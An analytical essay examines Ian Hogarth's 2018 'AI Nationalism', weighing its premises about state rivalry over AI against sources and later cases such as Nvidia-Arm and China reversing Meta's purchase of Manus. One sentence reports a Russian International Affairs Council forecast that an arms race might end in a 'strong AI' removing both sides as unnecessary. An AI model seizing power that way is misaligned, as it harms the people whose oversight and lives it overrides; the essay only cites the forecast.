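# Ian Hogarth's 2018 essay "AI Nationalism": its arguments and predictions

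## The essay, its author and the sources it drew on

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published the essay *AI Nationalism* on his personal website on 13 June 2018. He predicted that progress in artificial intelligence would set off a contest between states, in which governments would protect their own AI companies, stop foreigners from buying them and compete for the few people able to do the research. His main example was the United Kingdom, which had let Google buy the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014.

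Hogarth came to the subject from business. He studied engineering at Cambridge, then spent a year learning Mandarin in Beijing. According to his website, he built an early computer vision system in 2004 that sorted images of cancer biopsies. He also has a Cambridge master's degree in machine learning, according to Amsterdam Dance Event's speaker biography, *Ian Hogarth*. He left a job at the consultancy Bain in Singapore to start Songkick, a concert alert service he founded in 2007 with Michelle You and Pete Smith. He stepped down as its chief executive in early 2016, according to the music distributor The Orchard, two years after he began investing in machine learning start-ups. By April 2019 he had backed some 40 AI companies, mostly with £5,000 to £10,000 each, as John Thornhill reported in *AI angel-investor Ian Hogarth* (2019) for the news site Sifted.

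Hogarth's interest in politics came partly from a lawsuit, which he told Thornhill had made him curious about how politics, economics and technology are connected. Songkick sued the ticket seller Ticketmaster for anticompetitive behaviour in 2015, and Ticketmaster settled for $130 million in January 2018, five months before the essay appeared. Start-up investors often make their money when a larger company buys the start-up, so a policy of blocking takeovers would not obviously have served Hogarth's own financial interests.

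The essay began as a talk that Hogarth gave in different versions over nine months to AI researchers, investors, politicians and civil servants. He said he got early feedback at a 2017 machine learning conference at Ditchley, a British foundation that hosts private policy discussions. Little of that feedback is likely to become public, because Ditchley's reports never attribute comments to individuals, according to its *Past Events* page. Hogarth also thanked others for conversations and comments, including Jack Clark, then at the AI laboratory OpenAI, and Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher whose work he relied on for much of what he wrote about China.

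Hogarth expected machine learning, in which software learns a task from data or practice instead of following hand-written rules, to affect almost every area of national policy. He borrowed Clark's word "omni-use" to describe it. He argued that as machine learning changed economies and armies, it would create instability within and between countries, and governments would have to act. They would promote "domestic champions", his term for world-leading commercial AI companies headquartered in a given country, and keep foreign buyers away from them. The resulting race would speed up research and could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. He called this state of affairs "AI Nationalism". He offered it as a forecast and said that he thought nationalism was dangerous.

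### The events Hogarth had in view

Hogarth supported the forecast with a list of events from 2014 to May 2018, which he described as the key moments so far in an arms race. He used the term mostly figuratively, for a competition in which each side's gains depend partly on its lead over the others, and to a lesser extent literally, for autonomous weapons and cyberattack.

Hogarth started with semiconductors, the chips on which machine learning runs. In 2014 the Chinese government launched a National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, nicknamed the Big Fund, to build up its domestic chip makers. Hogarth gave the fund's size as 138 billion yuan ($21.9 billion) in the list of events and as about $140 billion elsewhere. Three months earlier, Ding (2018) had reported in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the fund had raised a little over $20 billion and that China was aiming for $138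 billion in all. The larger number was thus a goal, which Hogarth presented as an estimate of total investment.

Then came Go, the board game invented in China. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, while sixty million people watched. Two professors who advised on China's later AI strategy called the match a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, and in April 2016 Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the result meant for command in war. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and China blocked live video coverage. (Ding puts the match in 2016; Hogarth has the right year.)

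Hogarth wrongly described AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, as an example of "transfer learning", which means reusing what a system has learned in one task to do better at another. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and surpassed the best existing programs at chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind trained it separately for each game, starting from random play each time, so nothing it learned about Go helped it at chess. The same training method worked for all three games, which is still notable, but this gives less support than Hogarth supposed to the idea of intelligence carrying over from one field to another. That idea made the program look like a small step towards AGI, though Hogarth added that a huge gulf remained.

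The remaining entries concern money and takeovers. In 2016 South Korea announced $863 million for AI research over five years, partly in response to AlphaGo, and Germany failed to prevent a €4.5 billion Chinese takeover of the industrial robot maker Kuka. In 2017 the Pentagon raised concerns about American technology passing to China, and the US government made more use of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. China published its national AI plan that July.

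By early 2018 governments were acting faster. France announced in January that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval, and in March it promised €1.5 billion for AI over four years. The United Kingdom followed in April with a £600 million plan, and the European Commission called for €20 billion of investment by 2020. The American government considered using emergency economic powers to block partnerships between American and Chinese companies, not only acquisitions. In May South Korea raised its programme to $2.2 billion.

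The largest of these interventions was President Trump's veto, in March 2018, of a $117 billion bid for the American chip designer Qualcomm. Hogarth cited it as an example of tension between the United States and China over chips, but he did not name the bidder, Broadcom, a chip company that then had its headquarters in Singapore. China was a factor in the decision because American officials feared that a weakened Qualcomm would lose ground to the Chinese company Huawei in mobile networks, but the bidder was not Chinese. Hogarth could have used a clearer example from Ding. In September 2017 the White House stopped a Chinese state-backed fund from acquiring an American semiconductor company, which was only the fourth time that a president had blocked an acquisition on national security grounds.

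### China's 2017 plan

No government had gone further than China in putting its plans for AI in writing. The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Within two weeks, DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy. The State Council set targets for three dates, with a figure for the core AI industry and a larger one for related industries.

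| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

Ding cites an estimate that the output of China's core AI industry was about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the goal for 2020 implied tenfold growth in three years.

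To get there, the State Council proposed to recruit leading scientists from abroad and make AI an academic discipline with its own institutes and more places for doctoral students. It set up a "megaproject", a large state research programme, for basic theory and shared technologies. Public money would fund basic research and attract private capital, while small companies and start-ups would get tax breaks. Chinese AI companies would get official help with overseas mergers and acquisitions, which Germany had failed to stop and the United States was beginning to resist. The State Council also wanted civilian laboratories and the armed forces to share AI research, with military command and decision-making among the intended uses.

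Hogarth took only the aim of leading the world by 2030 from China's official AI plan. He listed it alongside measures he had gathered elsewhere: a $2 billion technology park in Beijing, the chip fund, incentives for foreign researchers, and a law requiring a review of data before it leaves the country. The plan, which predates his essay by eleven months, also states that "AI has become a new focus of international competition" and asserts that the major developed countries were already treating it as a matter of national strategy. This is close to Hogarth's own thesis, and he could have cited it in support, along with the plan's section on military and civilian research.

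Other passages fit less well with Hogarth's picture of a state far ahead of everyone else in strategy. The drafters conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that its supply of top researchers fell far short of demand. Hogarth agreed about chips and called them the weakest link. The drafters wanted the market to lead and companies to choose their own technical direction. They also promised laws, ethical norms and safety assessment for AI by 2025, and a role for China in international AI governance, which Hogarth left out.

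### What Ding, Lee, Mazzucato and Yergin supplied

Hogarth relied for his account of China on Ding, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and read Chinese policy documents in the original. He cited Ding as saying that China saw itself as behind the United States in AI policy and was trying to catch up. Much else in the essay also appears in Ding's report, including the long title of the military workshop on AlphaGo. Both describe how the Chinese state steered its big companies into chosen fields. In November 2017 the science ministry named Baidu to lead on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities, Tencent on medical imaging and the speech company iFlytek on voice. Both also describe a proposal for the state to take 1% "special management shares" in large technology companies, which would give it seats on their boards.

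Ding wrote partly to correct the idea that China was winning. His index covered four drivers of AI progress: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he estimated a country's share of the world total, using proxies such as the number of mobile phone users for data, and then averaged the shares. The United States scored 33 and China 17. China led only in data, which would have needed more than four times the weight of each other driver for the two countries to tie. Ding called the index a first cut, and its proxies are crude. Hogarth did not mention it, although it was the most systematic comparison in any of his sources.

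Hogarth chose more dramatic numbers, writing that Chinese start-ups had taken an "astonishing" 48% of the money invested in AI start-ups worldwide in 2017, up from 11% the year before. The percentages are correct and come from the research firm CB Insights. But China had only about 9% of the deals, so the average Chinese deal must have been roughly nine times the size of the average deal elsewhere. This points to a few enormous investments rather than a broad population of start-ups. Ding had already counted the 48% in his index, and China still scored half as much as the United States. For 2012 to 2016, he gives a total of $2.6 billion for Chinese AI companies and $17.2 billion for American ones.

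Hogarth's figure for Chinese research should also be treated with caution. He repeated an estimate by Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, that China's share of papers submitted to big AI conferences had risen from 5% to 50% in a decade. By Ding's figures, researchers at Chinese institutions gave 12% of presentations at one leading conference in 2010 and 20.5% in 2015. Moore may still have been right, because Ding's figures cover presented rather than submitted papers, and the years differ. Hogarth also noted that quantity is not quality and that researchers in North America and Europe remained the most influential.

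Hogarth drew his account of what AI would mean for countries other than the United States and China from Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who had earlier run Google's business in China. Lee's New York Times article of June 2017, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that countries without large AI companies to tax would become economic dependents of the United States or China. Hogarth quoted the warning at length. He also credited Lee with the observation that the seven largest AI companies were all American or Chinese, though his list has Apple where Lee's has Microsoft. Lee's claim was narrower than Hogarth's, because he was describing companies that dominated the consumer internet and made heavy use of AI. The two men also differed about AGI, which Lee thought might be hundreds of years away, if it ever came. Lee based his argument about dependency only on the software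 of 2017 and its effect on jobs and profits.

One of the two books that the essay drew on for its history, *The Entrepreneurial State* by the economist Mariana Mazzucato, argues that governments have paid for much of the risky, long-term research that private companies later turn into products. Hogarth told Thornhill that the book upended his view of the world by showing him how far his own career had rested on knowledge created by the state. In the essay he used it to point out that Google was now paying for this kind of research at DeepMind, and that a company's interests may not match those of any government. Thousands of Google employees had just protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google had decided not to renew the contract.

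Hogarth took a precedent for how governments treat companies of national importance from Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry. According to Yergin, the US government alternated for decades between promoting the big American oil companies abroad as instruments of national strategy and attacking them at home as greedy monopolies. Hogarth expected the government to support the American technology giants for as long as it worried more about China than about monopoly.

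## The argument that machine learning would set states against each other, and its first critics

Hogarth did not number the steps of his argument, but it has five premises:

1. Machine learning is omni-use, so it will affect nearly every part of the economy, the armed forces and science.
2. It will therefore create economic, military and scientific instability.
3. The country that leads in AI will take most of the gains.
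4. Governments cannot afford to fall behind, so they will protect and promote their own AI companies.
5. Their rivalry will speed up research and shorten the time to AGI.

Hogarth expected machine learning to create vast new businesses and eliminate millions of jobs, with effects that varied by country. Car making contributed over 10% of Germany's GDP and 4% of the United Kingdom's, so self-driving cars would matter more to Germany. High wages would also make automation more attractive. Avidbots, a Canadian company in which he had invested, found that demand for its cleaning robots grew fastest in Australia, where cleaners cost more. He expected militaries to gain better cyberattack and cyber defence, and weapons that act partly on their own. He thought the effect on science might be the most profound, because more general AI could speed up research in every field. He gave the example of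 a country using AI to build the first viable fusion reactor.

In each case Hogarth described an extreme outcome, in which one country ends up with the strongest economy, military supremacy or a technological lead like that of Wakanda, the fictional African country in Marvel's comics and films. He did not estimate how likely these outcomes were, but they are his main support for the premise that the leader takes most of the gains. Without that premise, governments would have much less reason to race.

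### Whether AI was powerful enough, and whether a lead would last

Some early readers did not accept that there was anything to race for. In a small MetaFilter discussion in August 2018, *AI nationalism or AI without borders?* (2018), one commenter wrote that there was no AI and no prospect of it any time soon, which later progress proved wrong.

*AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, a Russian International Affairs Council survey of the national AI strategies published by the end of August 2018, expresses the doubt more carefully. Its author, the founder of the company Witology, argued that the expected advantages of AI were extrapolations from recent progress, not capabilities of existing systems. But the author thought Hogarth could still be right about how governments would behave, because politicians and generals act on their expectations, and an arms race, once started,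 can continue even if the technology disappoints.

Another MetaFilter reader doubted that any lead would last. The reader wrote that machine learning was still largely mathematics, and that the Chinese company Baidu could rebuild AlphaGo from a broad knowledge of how it worked. A thousand scientists working for years on one goal might achieve something amazing, as the Manhattan Project did with the first atomic bombs, but other countries soon had bombs too.

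Hogarth's partial answer was that leading laboratories would stop publishing some of their research, mainly to keep it from terrorists and rogue states, and that this secrecy would favour the largest countries and companies. Secrecy does slow imitators, but the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States. A short lead could still decide a war. It is less clear why a country with the first fusion reactor would keep its advantage for long, and Hogarth did not explain why others would fail to copy the reactor.

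### Why governments would act, and what their rivalry would do

Hogarth conceded that talent and capital cross borders. DeepMind's first investors came from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong, its staff came from many countries, and it had offices in Canada and France. According to figures he quoted from Ding, Chinese-backed investments in American start-ups rose from 19 in 2016 to 31 in 2017, and American-backed investments in Chinese start-ups rose from 5 to 20. Foreigners also owned large parts of China's national champions. The South African company Naspers, for example, held a third of Tencent. A government that supports a national champion may therefore enrich foreign shareholders, and cutting the company off from the rest of the world may damage it.

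Hogarth replied that machine learning would cause so much instability that governments would have to put their own citizens first, but this mostly repeats the premise in dispute. The Russian International Affairs Council article gave a better reply, that cross-border ties were themselves a cause of nationalism. Google's parent company had an AI laboratory in China, Chinese investors held stakes in promising Silicon Valley companies, and thousands of Chinese students attended the best American universities. An American official worried about China will see each of these as a way for technology to leak out. The article called the problem "technological entanglement" and predicted that governments would respond by restricting investment, exports, open publication and the movement of researchers. The United States was considering a block on partnerships with Chinese companies, which supports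 this view.

The same author added a second trend, "AI nationalization". Hogarth had included the nationalisation of AI companies among nine possible state actions, but the author used the term more broadly to mean that governments would combine state and private resources for military and geopolitical ends, as China was doing under its policy of military-civil fusion. Google's withdrawal from its Pentagon contract was an obstacle, but the author thought the United States might overcome such resistance if Americans came to see the threat from China as serious enough.

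Another objection is that AI may not have caused the events Hogarth listed. Kuka made industrial robots. Aixtron, a German company whose sale to a Chinese buyer the United States blocked, made chip-production equipment that American weapons systems relied on. Qualcomm designed chips, mostly for phones. China set up its chip fund two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It had an ordinary commercial reason to do so, because by 2018 it was spending more on imported semiconductor products than on oil. Hogarth's answer was that better chips drive progress in machine learning. This is true, but governments also want chips for phones, cars and missiles. American complaints about China in 2018 also extended well beyond AI to forced technology transfer, stolen intellectual property, subsidies and state-backed takeovers in many industries.

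France's takeover rule, South Korea's research programme and China's 2017 plan fit Hogarth's explanation better, because all three were specifically about AI. By mid-2018 AI had given governments another reason to intervene, but the United States and China would have been rivals even without it.

The last premise, that this rivalry would speed up AI, depends on governments spending much more. Hogarth cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the largest technology companies spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016, far more than any government. He asked what would happen if the United Kingdom, which had promised roughly £500 million over several years, spent closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion. Total investment could then grow by a factor of 10 to 100. He admitted that more money does not always bring more progress. His figures also imply that companies were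 already competing to develop AI, so rivalry between states would at first add fairly little. The secrecy he predicted could even slow research, because laboratories would learn less from one another.

The Russian International Affairs Council article took the argument further than Hogarth did. It predicted that the arms race would end in a third world war or, less probably, in a "strong AI" that would remove both sides as unnecessary.

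### The comparisons with oil and nuclear weapons

Hogarth used oil and nuclear technology as precedents because both have civilian and military uses and governments quickly took a leading role in both. As evidence, he cited the United States' 6,800 nuclear warheads and the 695 million barrels of oil in its strategic reserve.

The comparison with oil works best for the relationship between states and powerful foreign companies. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare the oil industry with the "sovereign AI" that companies now sell to governments. These products include data centres, cloud services and language models, and are supposed to make a country less dependent on others. Sellers of both oil and AI have promised economic growth and national power. In the twentieth century, American and British oil companies obtained exclusive rights to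 land in the Middle East, which weakened the host states' control of their own territory. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk for countries that buy sovereign AI from a foreign supplier.

They also point out that AI companies go abroad to sell a resource, unlike the oil companies, which went to buy one. AI companies present their product as something every country can grow, whereas oil exists only in certain places. These limits to the comparison matter for Hogarth's argument about dependency, because an oil-producing state could eventually nationalise its oil fields, but a country that imports its AI has much less to seize.

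Data is a closer equivalent to oil in the ground. In *The birth of AI nationalism*, a New Statesman article, the consultant Sebastian Spence (2019) expected data to shape alliances as oil had done. But unlike oil, data can be copied, so a country that gives its data to one company can give the same data to another.

Hogarth used the example of nuclear weapons mainly to make two points, about how few people have the necessary talent and how quickly a government can act. He guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, and he compared them to the few physicists who could design an atomic bomb. The American government at first ignored the physicist Leo Szilard, who had seen early what nuclear physics could lead to. Then, within three years, it spent $25 billion in 2016 prices on the Manhattan Project and employed over 100,000 people.

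However, governments built the atomic bomb, whereas Hogarth wrote that the big technology companies knew more about machine learning than any state did. A bomb also requires scarce material and large industrial plants, while anyone can copy software once it has leaked. According to a book on cyberwar that he quoted, a missile leaves a visible trail, but a cyberattack can stay hidden for months or years, and cyber weapons spread to far more countries and groups than the two sides that faced each other in the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence requires each side to know who attacked it, so the Cold War is a poor guide to competition involving cyberattacks.

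Spence was more hopeful. Governments had adapted to nuclear weapons and avoided the destruction that people feared in 1945, so he thought AI too might reshape the international system without breaking it. But he also warned that autonomous submarines could learn to find and disarm nuclear weapons, which would undermine deterrence because it relies on the ability to strike back. Hogarth wanted something like the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Matt Clifford replied in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, that the plan had failed.

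### Countries without AI companies of their own

Hogarth saw economic dependency as the more immediate danger for most countries. He argued that seven American and Chinese companies (Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) took most of the commercial gains from machine learning and paid little tax. The effective tax rate reported by the ten largest multinationals, five of them American technology companies, had fallen from 34% to 24% since 2000, and these multinationals paid even less outside their home markets.

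Automation would meanwhile eliminate jobs everywhere, and only the United States and China could tax the profits to support people who lost theirs. Lee therefore warned that other countries would become dependent on whichever of the two supplied most of their AI software, accepting welfare subsidies from it in return for letting its companies keep profiting from their citizens. Hogarth called this arrangement "a new kind of colonialism".

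Clifford called such countries "AI client states". Hogarth's own term was "customer state", which differs in meaning. Lee was describing a country that needs money, while Clifford meant a country without strategic AI of its own that has to align itself with one of the two powers. That is a political relationship, and it could arise without any subsidies.

The step about tax is the weakest. Hogarth's figures show that big companies paid little tax abroad, but not that other governments could not collect more. A government can change its rules, for example by taxing a company's sales to its residents instead of the profits the company declares there. A country with two possible suppliers can also try to play them off against each other. Hogarth himself did not think dependency was inevitable. The computing needed for leading research cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which was small compared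 with government budgets, so he thought Germany, Singapore, the United Kingdom or Canada could in theory compete.

### Zimbabwe's deal with CloudWalk

Hogarth's example of the new relationships was an agreement that Zimbabwe signed in the spring of 2018 with CloudWalk, a start-up from Guangzhou in southern China. As Hogarth described it, Zimbabwe would export a database of its citizens' faces, which CloudWalk would use to improve its algorithms, and would get face recognition technology in exchange. The agreement covered financial services, airports, railway and bus stations, and a national face database, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*.

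The faces had commercial value because developers had trained face recognition mostly on photographs of white people. A company with millions of African faces could hope to overtake its American and European competitors. Sumaya Nur Hussein's law review article on the deal, *Win-win or win lose?*, cites a 2018 test of three systems that classify faces by gender, in which error rates were up to 34 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

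The exchange had not yet taken place, however, when Hogarth published the essay. Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* reported that in May 2018 CloudWalk was still waiting for Zimbabwe's database and was training its software on faces it had collected itself. The coming election had affected the project, and Zimbabwe still needed cameras and a better network. The public knew little about the terms. MISA Zimbabwe, a group that campaigns for media freedom, described the details of Zimbabwe's recent agreements with China as sketchy in its *Digest* (2018), and got its information about this one from the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper.

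Later reports disagree about what happened. A 2022 Biometric Update article is headlined *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking*, but according to its text, CloudWalk was only getting nearer to a database of registered voters. The most detailed account is L. Travers's *Algorithmic Coloniality?*, a 2024 study for which ten Zimbabwean experts gave interviews or answered surveys. Travers cites researchers who believe the deal stalled after Zimbabwe asked for a discount, but also writes that the government handed over huge amounts of biometric data. Travers supports the second claim with press reports, a letter from MISA Zimbabwe and remarks by two of the experts, one of whom said that evidence was now emerging but didn't specify it. Zimbabwe may well have sent the data, but nobody has publicly documented the transfer.

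It is also unclear how much Zimbabwe received. Travers reports that cameras from CloudWalk and a larger Chinese company, Hikvision, were collecting data at airports and border posts, but accounts conflict about how well the network functions. As of 2020, Zimbabwean court records contained no public convictions based on the cameras. In September 2025, Natasha Msonza found in *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* that Zimbabwe was still at an early stage of using AI in government, mainly for identity systems and city surveillance.

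The example fits only part of the dependency argument. CloudWalk was not one of the seven giants, and Zimbabwe was not seeking welfare payments to make up for jobs lost to AI. In Travers's account, the ruling party wanted surveillance to help it stay in power, and Zimbabwe's dependence on China came largely from debt. For example, a Chinese state bank lent the money for a $98 million broadband upgrade by the network company Huawei. The closest match to Hogarth's point about tax is that the government exempted Huawei from income tax and later refunded it for the years back to 2009. But Zimbabwe gave up that revenue by choice, and Huawei's main business there was networks. The government also did not always provide data in place of money. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) reports that in 2020 the government spent $20 million on the first phase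 of a surveillance network with Huawei, though Huawei has disputed this.

### The essay's reception and the later uses of its title

Most of the published responses in the first year were favourable and did little to test Hogarth's evidence. Clifford called the essay "superb" within days and presented AI nationalism as the next big idea in geopolitics, though he disagreed mildly about the Labour Party. Hogarth had thanked him for feedback on the draft, so he was not an independent reader. One MetaFilter reader dismissed the section on China as alarmist but admitted to not knowing the subject well.

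The press mostly repeated the argument. Less than two weeks after the essay appeared, The Next Web's *Expert predicts 'AI nationalism' will change geopolitical landscape* (2018) repeated Andrew Moore's figure for Chinese conference papers without saying it was an estimate. It also used "AI nationalism" in a new way. Hogarth had predicted that governments would start to intervene, but The Next Web described the United States as already nationalist because it had no AI policy and ignored calls for international talks. In April 2019 Spence wrote that Hogarth's prediction did not appear exaggerated. He mentioned the national strategies of Canada, France and India, and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever dominates AI will rule the world. These are good evidence of what governments wanted, but they are a weaker guide to what governments would do.

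The Russian International Affairs Council article examined the evidence more closely. It acknowledged Ding's index, which put China far behind the United States, but gave more weight to reports written for the US Congress, which included military programmes and put the two countries roughly level.

In *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?* (2021), the Cambridge researcher Kerry McInerney, then Kerry Mackereth, used "AI nationalism" mainly for the way Americans talked about an AI race with China. McInerney argued that this talk had racist and imperial origins. European colonisers had treated technology as a measure of how civilised a people was, and the old fear of a "Yellow Peril" had cast Asian countries as a threat to Western civilisation. McInerney's main example was the 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which described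 competition with China as a contest of values. McInerney did not defend China's own use of AI, and condemned its persecution of the Uyghurs.

The criticism applies to Hogarth only in part. McInerney cited him for his definition, misdating the essay to 2017, and did not examine his reasoning. Hogarth attributed the rivalry to economic and military incentives that would apply to any two large states, and he wrote of his respect and affection for China, where he had lived. But he called the competition an arms race, and he had presented the idea to politicians for months. McInerney cited researchers who had warned that such language can increase suspicion and encourage unsafe development. If they are right, a forecast of AI nationalism could help bring it about.

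By 2026 the phrase had gained another meaning. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach credited Hogarth with the term but used it mainly for the claim that American AI expresses national values such as innovation, open markets and democracy. One witness, the chief executive of an AI company, warned senators against China's "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's reliance on the market. Hogarth had expected rivalry with China to draw the state further into the industry, but in these hearings companies used that rivalry to argue for light regulation.

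## What governments were predicted to do, and what they have done

Hogarth listed nine things a government can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly in order of how often governments had done them over the previous decade:

1. Fund machine learning research and universities.
2. Help to write standards and regulations that suit the country and its companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital.
4. Invest directly in important companies.
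5. Become a major customer of domestic champions.
6. Block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block their partnerships with foreign companies.
9. Nationalise the most important ones.

His example of the fifth was SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company that sold to local and national government. Hogarth expected "a lot more activity at the bottom of the list" within a few years. In particular, he thought political leaders would consider blocking, or even reversing, takeovers of important AI start-ups.

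Hogarth gave no numbers or firm date, so the forecast is hard to refute. It was also fairly safe, because France and the United States were already restricting takeovers when he wrote.

Hogarth also predicted that governments would try to attract talent. He did not predict that they would limit the movement of researchers, though some later summaries say he did. That prediction comes from the Russian International Affairs Council article, published a few months after his essay.

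### The forecasts with dates

Sixteen days after the essay, Hogarth and Nathan Benaich, another investor in AI start-ups, published the first State of AI Report (2018), which became an annual survey of the field. It ended with eight predictions for the next twelve months. Four of these restated parts of the essay as claims that readers could check, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the grades.

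| Forecast for June 2018 to June 2019 | Published grade |
|---|---|
| An OECD government blocks a US or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine learning company worth over $100 million | Miss |
| American and Chinese technology companies buy European machine learning companies for a total of over $5 billion | Miss |
| Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes an explicit part of the US-Chinese trade war | Miss |
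| A major research institution "goes dark", keeping key work unpublished because of geopolitical concerns | Hit |

The authors grade their own forecasts in the following year's report and never edit the wording after publication. For 2018 they counted three hits, one partial hit and four misses.

Counting this forecast as a hit in the table was generous. The score was based on two decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, stopped publishing most of its research by default, and OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. The forecast required rivalry between states to be the reason, but neither organisation gave that reason. OpenAI said it was worried about malicious uses such as fake news and spam, and the institute did not want to help others build dangerous AI. Both decisions fit Hogarth's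 essay better, since the main reason for secrecy there was malicious users.

The forecast about chips came true in May 2020, eleven months after its deadline, when the United States stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei with American technology unless it had a licence. State of AI Report points out that chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. Hogarth also wrote in the essay that China's weakness in chips would make Taiwan and Korea more contested.

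Later events give less support to the forecast about takeovers. In one of the two best-known cases since then, no government formally blocked the deal, and in the other the government that blocked it was China's, which is not in the OECD.

### Nvidia and Arm

Arm, a company in Cambridge, England, designs the processor architecture used in almost every smartphone and licenses it to chip makers that compete with one another. The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought Arm in 2016. In September 2020 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. Weeks later, the 2020 State of AI Report predicted that Nvidia would not complete the purchase.

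In April 2021 the British government told its competition authority to examine Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm on national security and competition grounds. The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in October, and in December the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the purchase. Nvidia also needed China's approval but never got it. Nvidia and SoftBank gave up in February 2022, citing "significant regulatory challenges", according to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*. SoftBank listed Arm on New York's Nasdaq exchange in 2023 and kept about 90% of the shares.

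The State of AI Report argues that the deal failed because AI chips had become too strategically important for such a sale to go through without opposition. That is only part of the explanation, because the regulators' main complaint was commercial. Many of Nvidia's competitors relied on Arm's designs, and Nvidia could have restricted their access or learned about their plans. The FTC was also trying to prevent an American company from gaining control of an important foreign technology, which is the opposite of what "AI Nationalism" predicts a government would do. Britain's concern about security fits Hogarth's prediction better, but Arm had already been foreign-owned for five years by then, and it remained so.

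### Meta and Manus

The other case is much closer to what Hogarth described. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and launched the agent in March 2025. The company has no language model of its own and built Manus on Western ones, as Crellin reported in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026).

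In July 2025 the company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. This helped it get around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese restrictions on moving technology and capital abroad. In December Meta bought it for about $2 billion and announced that no Chinese ownership would remain.

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with the laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing, where officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them not to leave the country. This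 account comes from three people who spoke to the Financial Times, whose story Bloomberg summarised in *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). A day later the Chinese foreign ministry said it had no information about a ban, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

On 27 April the commission prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. China had never before used its foreign investment security rules, in force since 2021, to reverse a completed deal, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The firm's lawyers write that the commission probably chose these rules because export controls and data rules would not have let it undo a change of ownership, and a competition case would have been slow and required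 published reasons. The order named the Manus "project" instead of a company, which suggests that the commission wanted it to cover the business that began in China, not just the legal entity in Singapore.

It was initially unclear how Meta could comply, because Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and the earlier investors had received their money (Gordon, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some user data going back to late December (Deccan Chronicle, *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal*, 2026).

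Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the case ended. A person close to the deal told the Singaporean newspaper that Tencent, the investment firm HongShan and others had raised money to buy the shares back from Meta. On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced more than $500 million of further funding at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. The newspaper's sources said both founders could travel again, and Xiao had been in Singapore in late September for a product launch. The overseas headquarters remained in Singapore, but all 17 jobs Manus advertised on the day of the announcement were in Beijing.

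Hogarth had suggested that governments might reverse takeovers as well as block them, and China did so with Manus. This happened nearly eight years after his essay, later than "the next few years" would suggest. Manus was an odd company to protect, because it depended on American models. Gordon thinks it may not have been particularly strategic, and that the government acted because the company had so plainly tried to escape Chinese regulation by moving to Singapore. If so, the aim was partly to deter other founders from doing the same.

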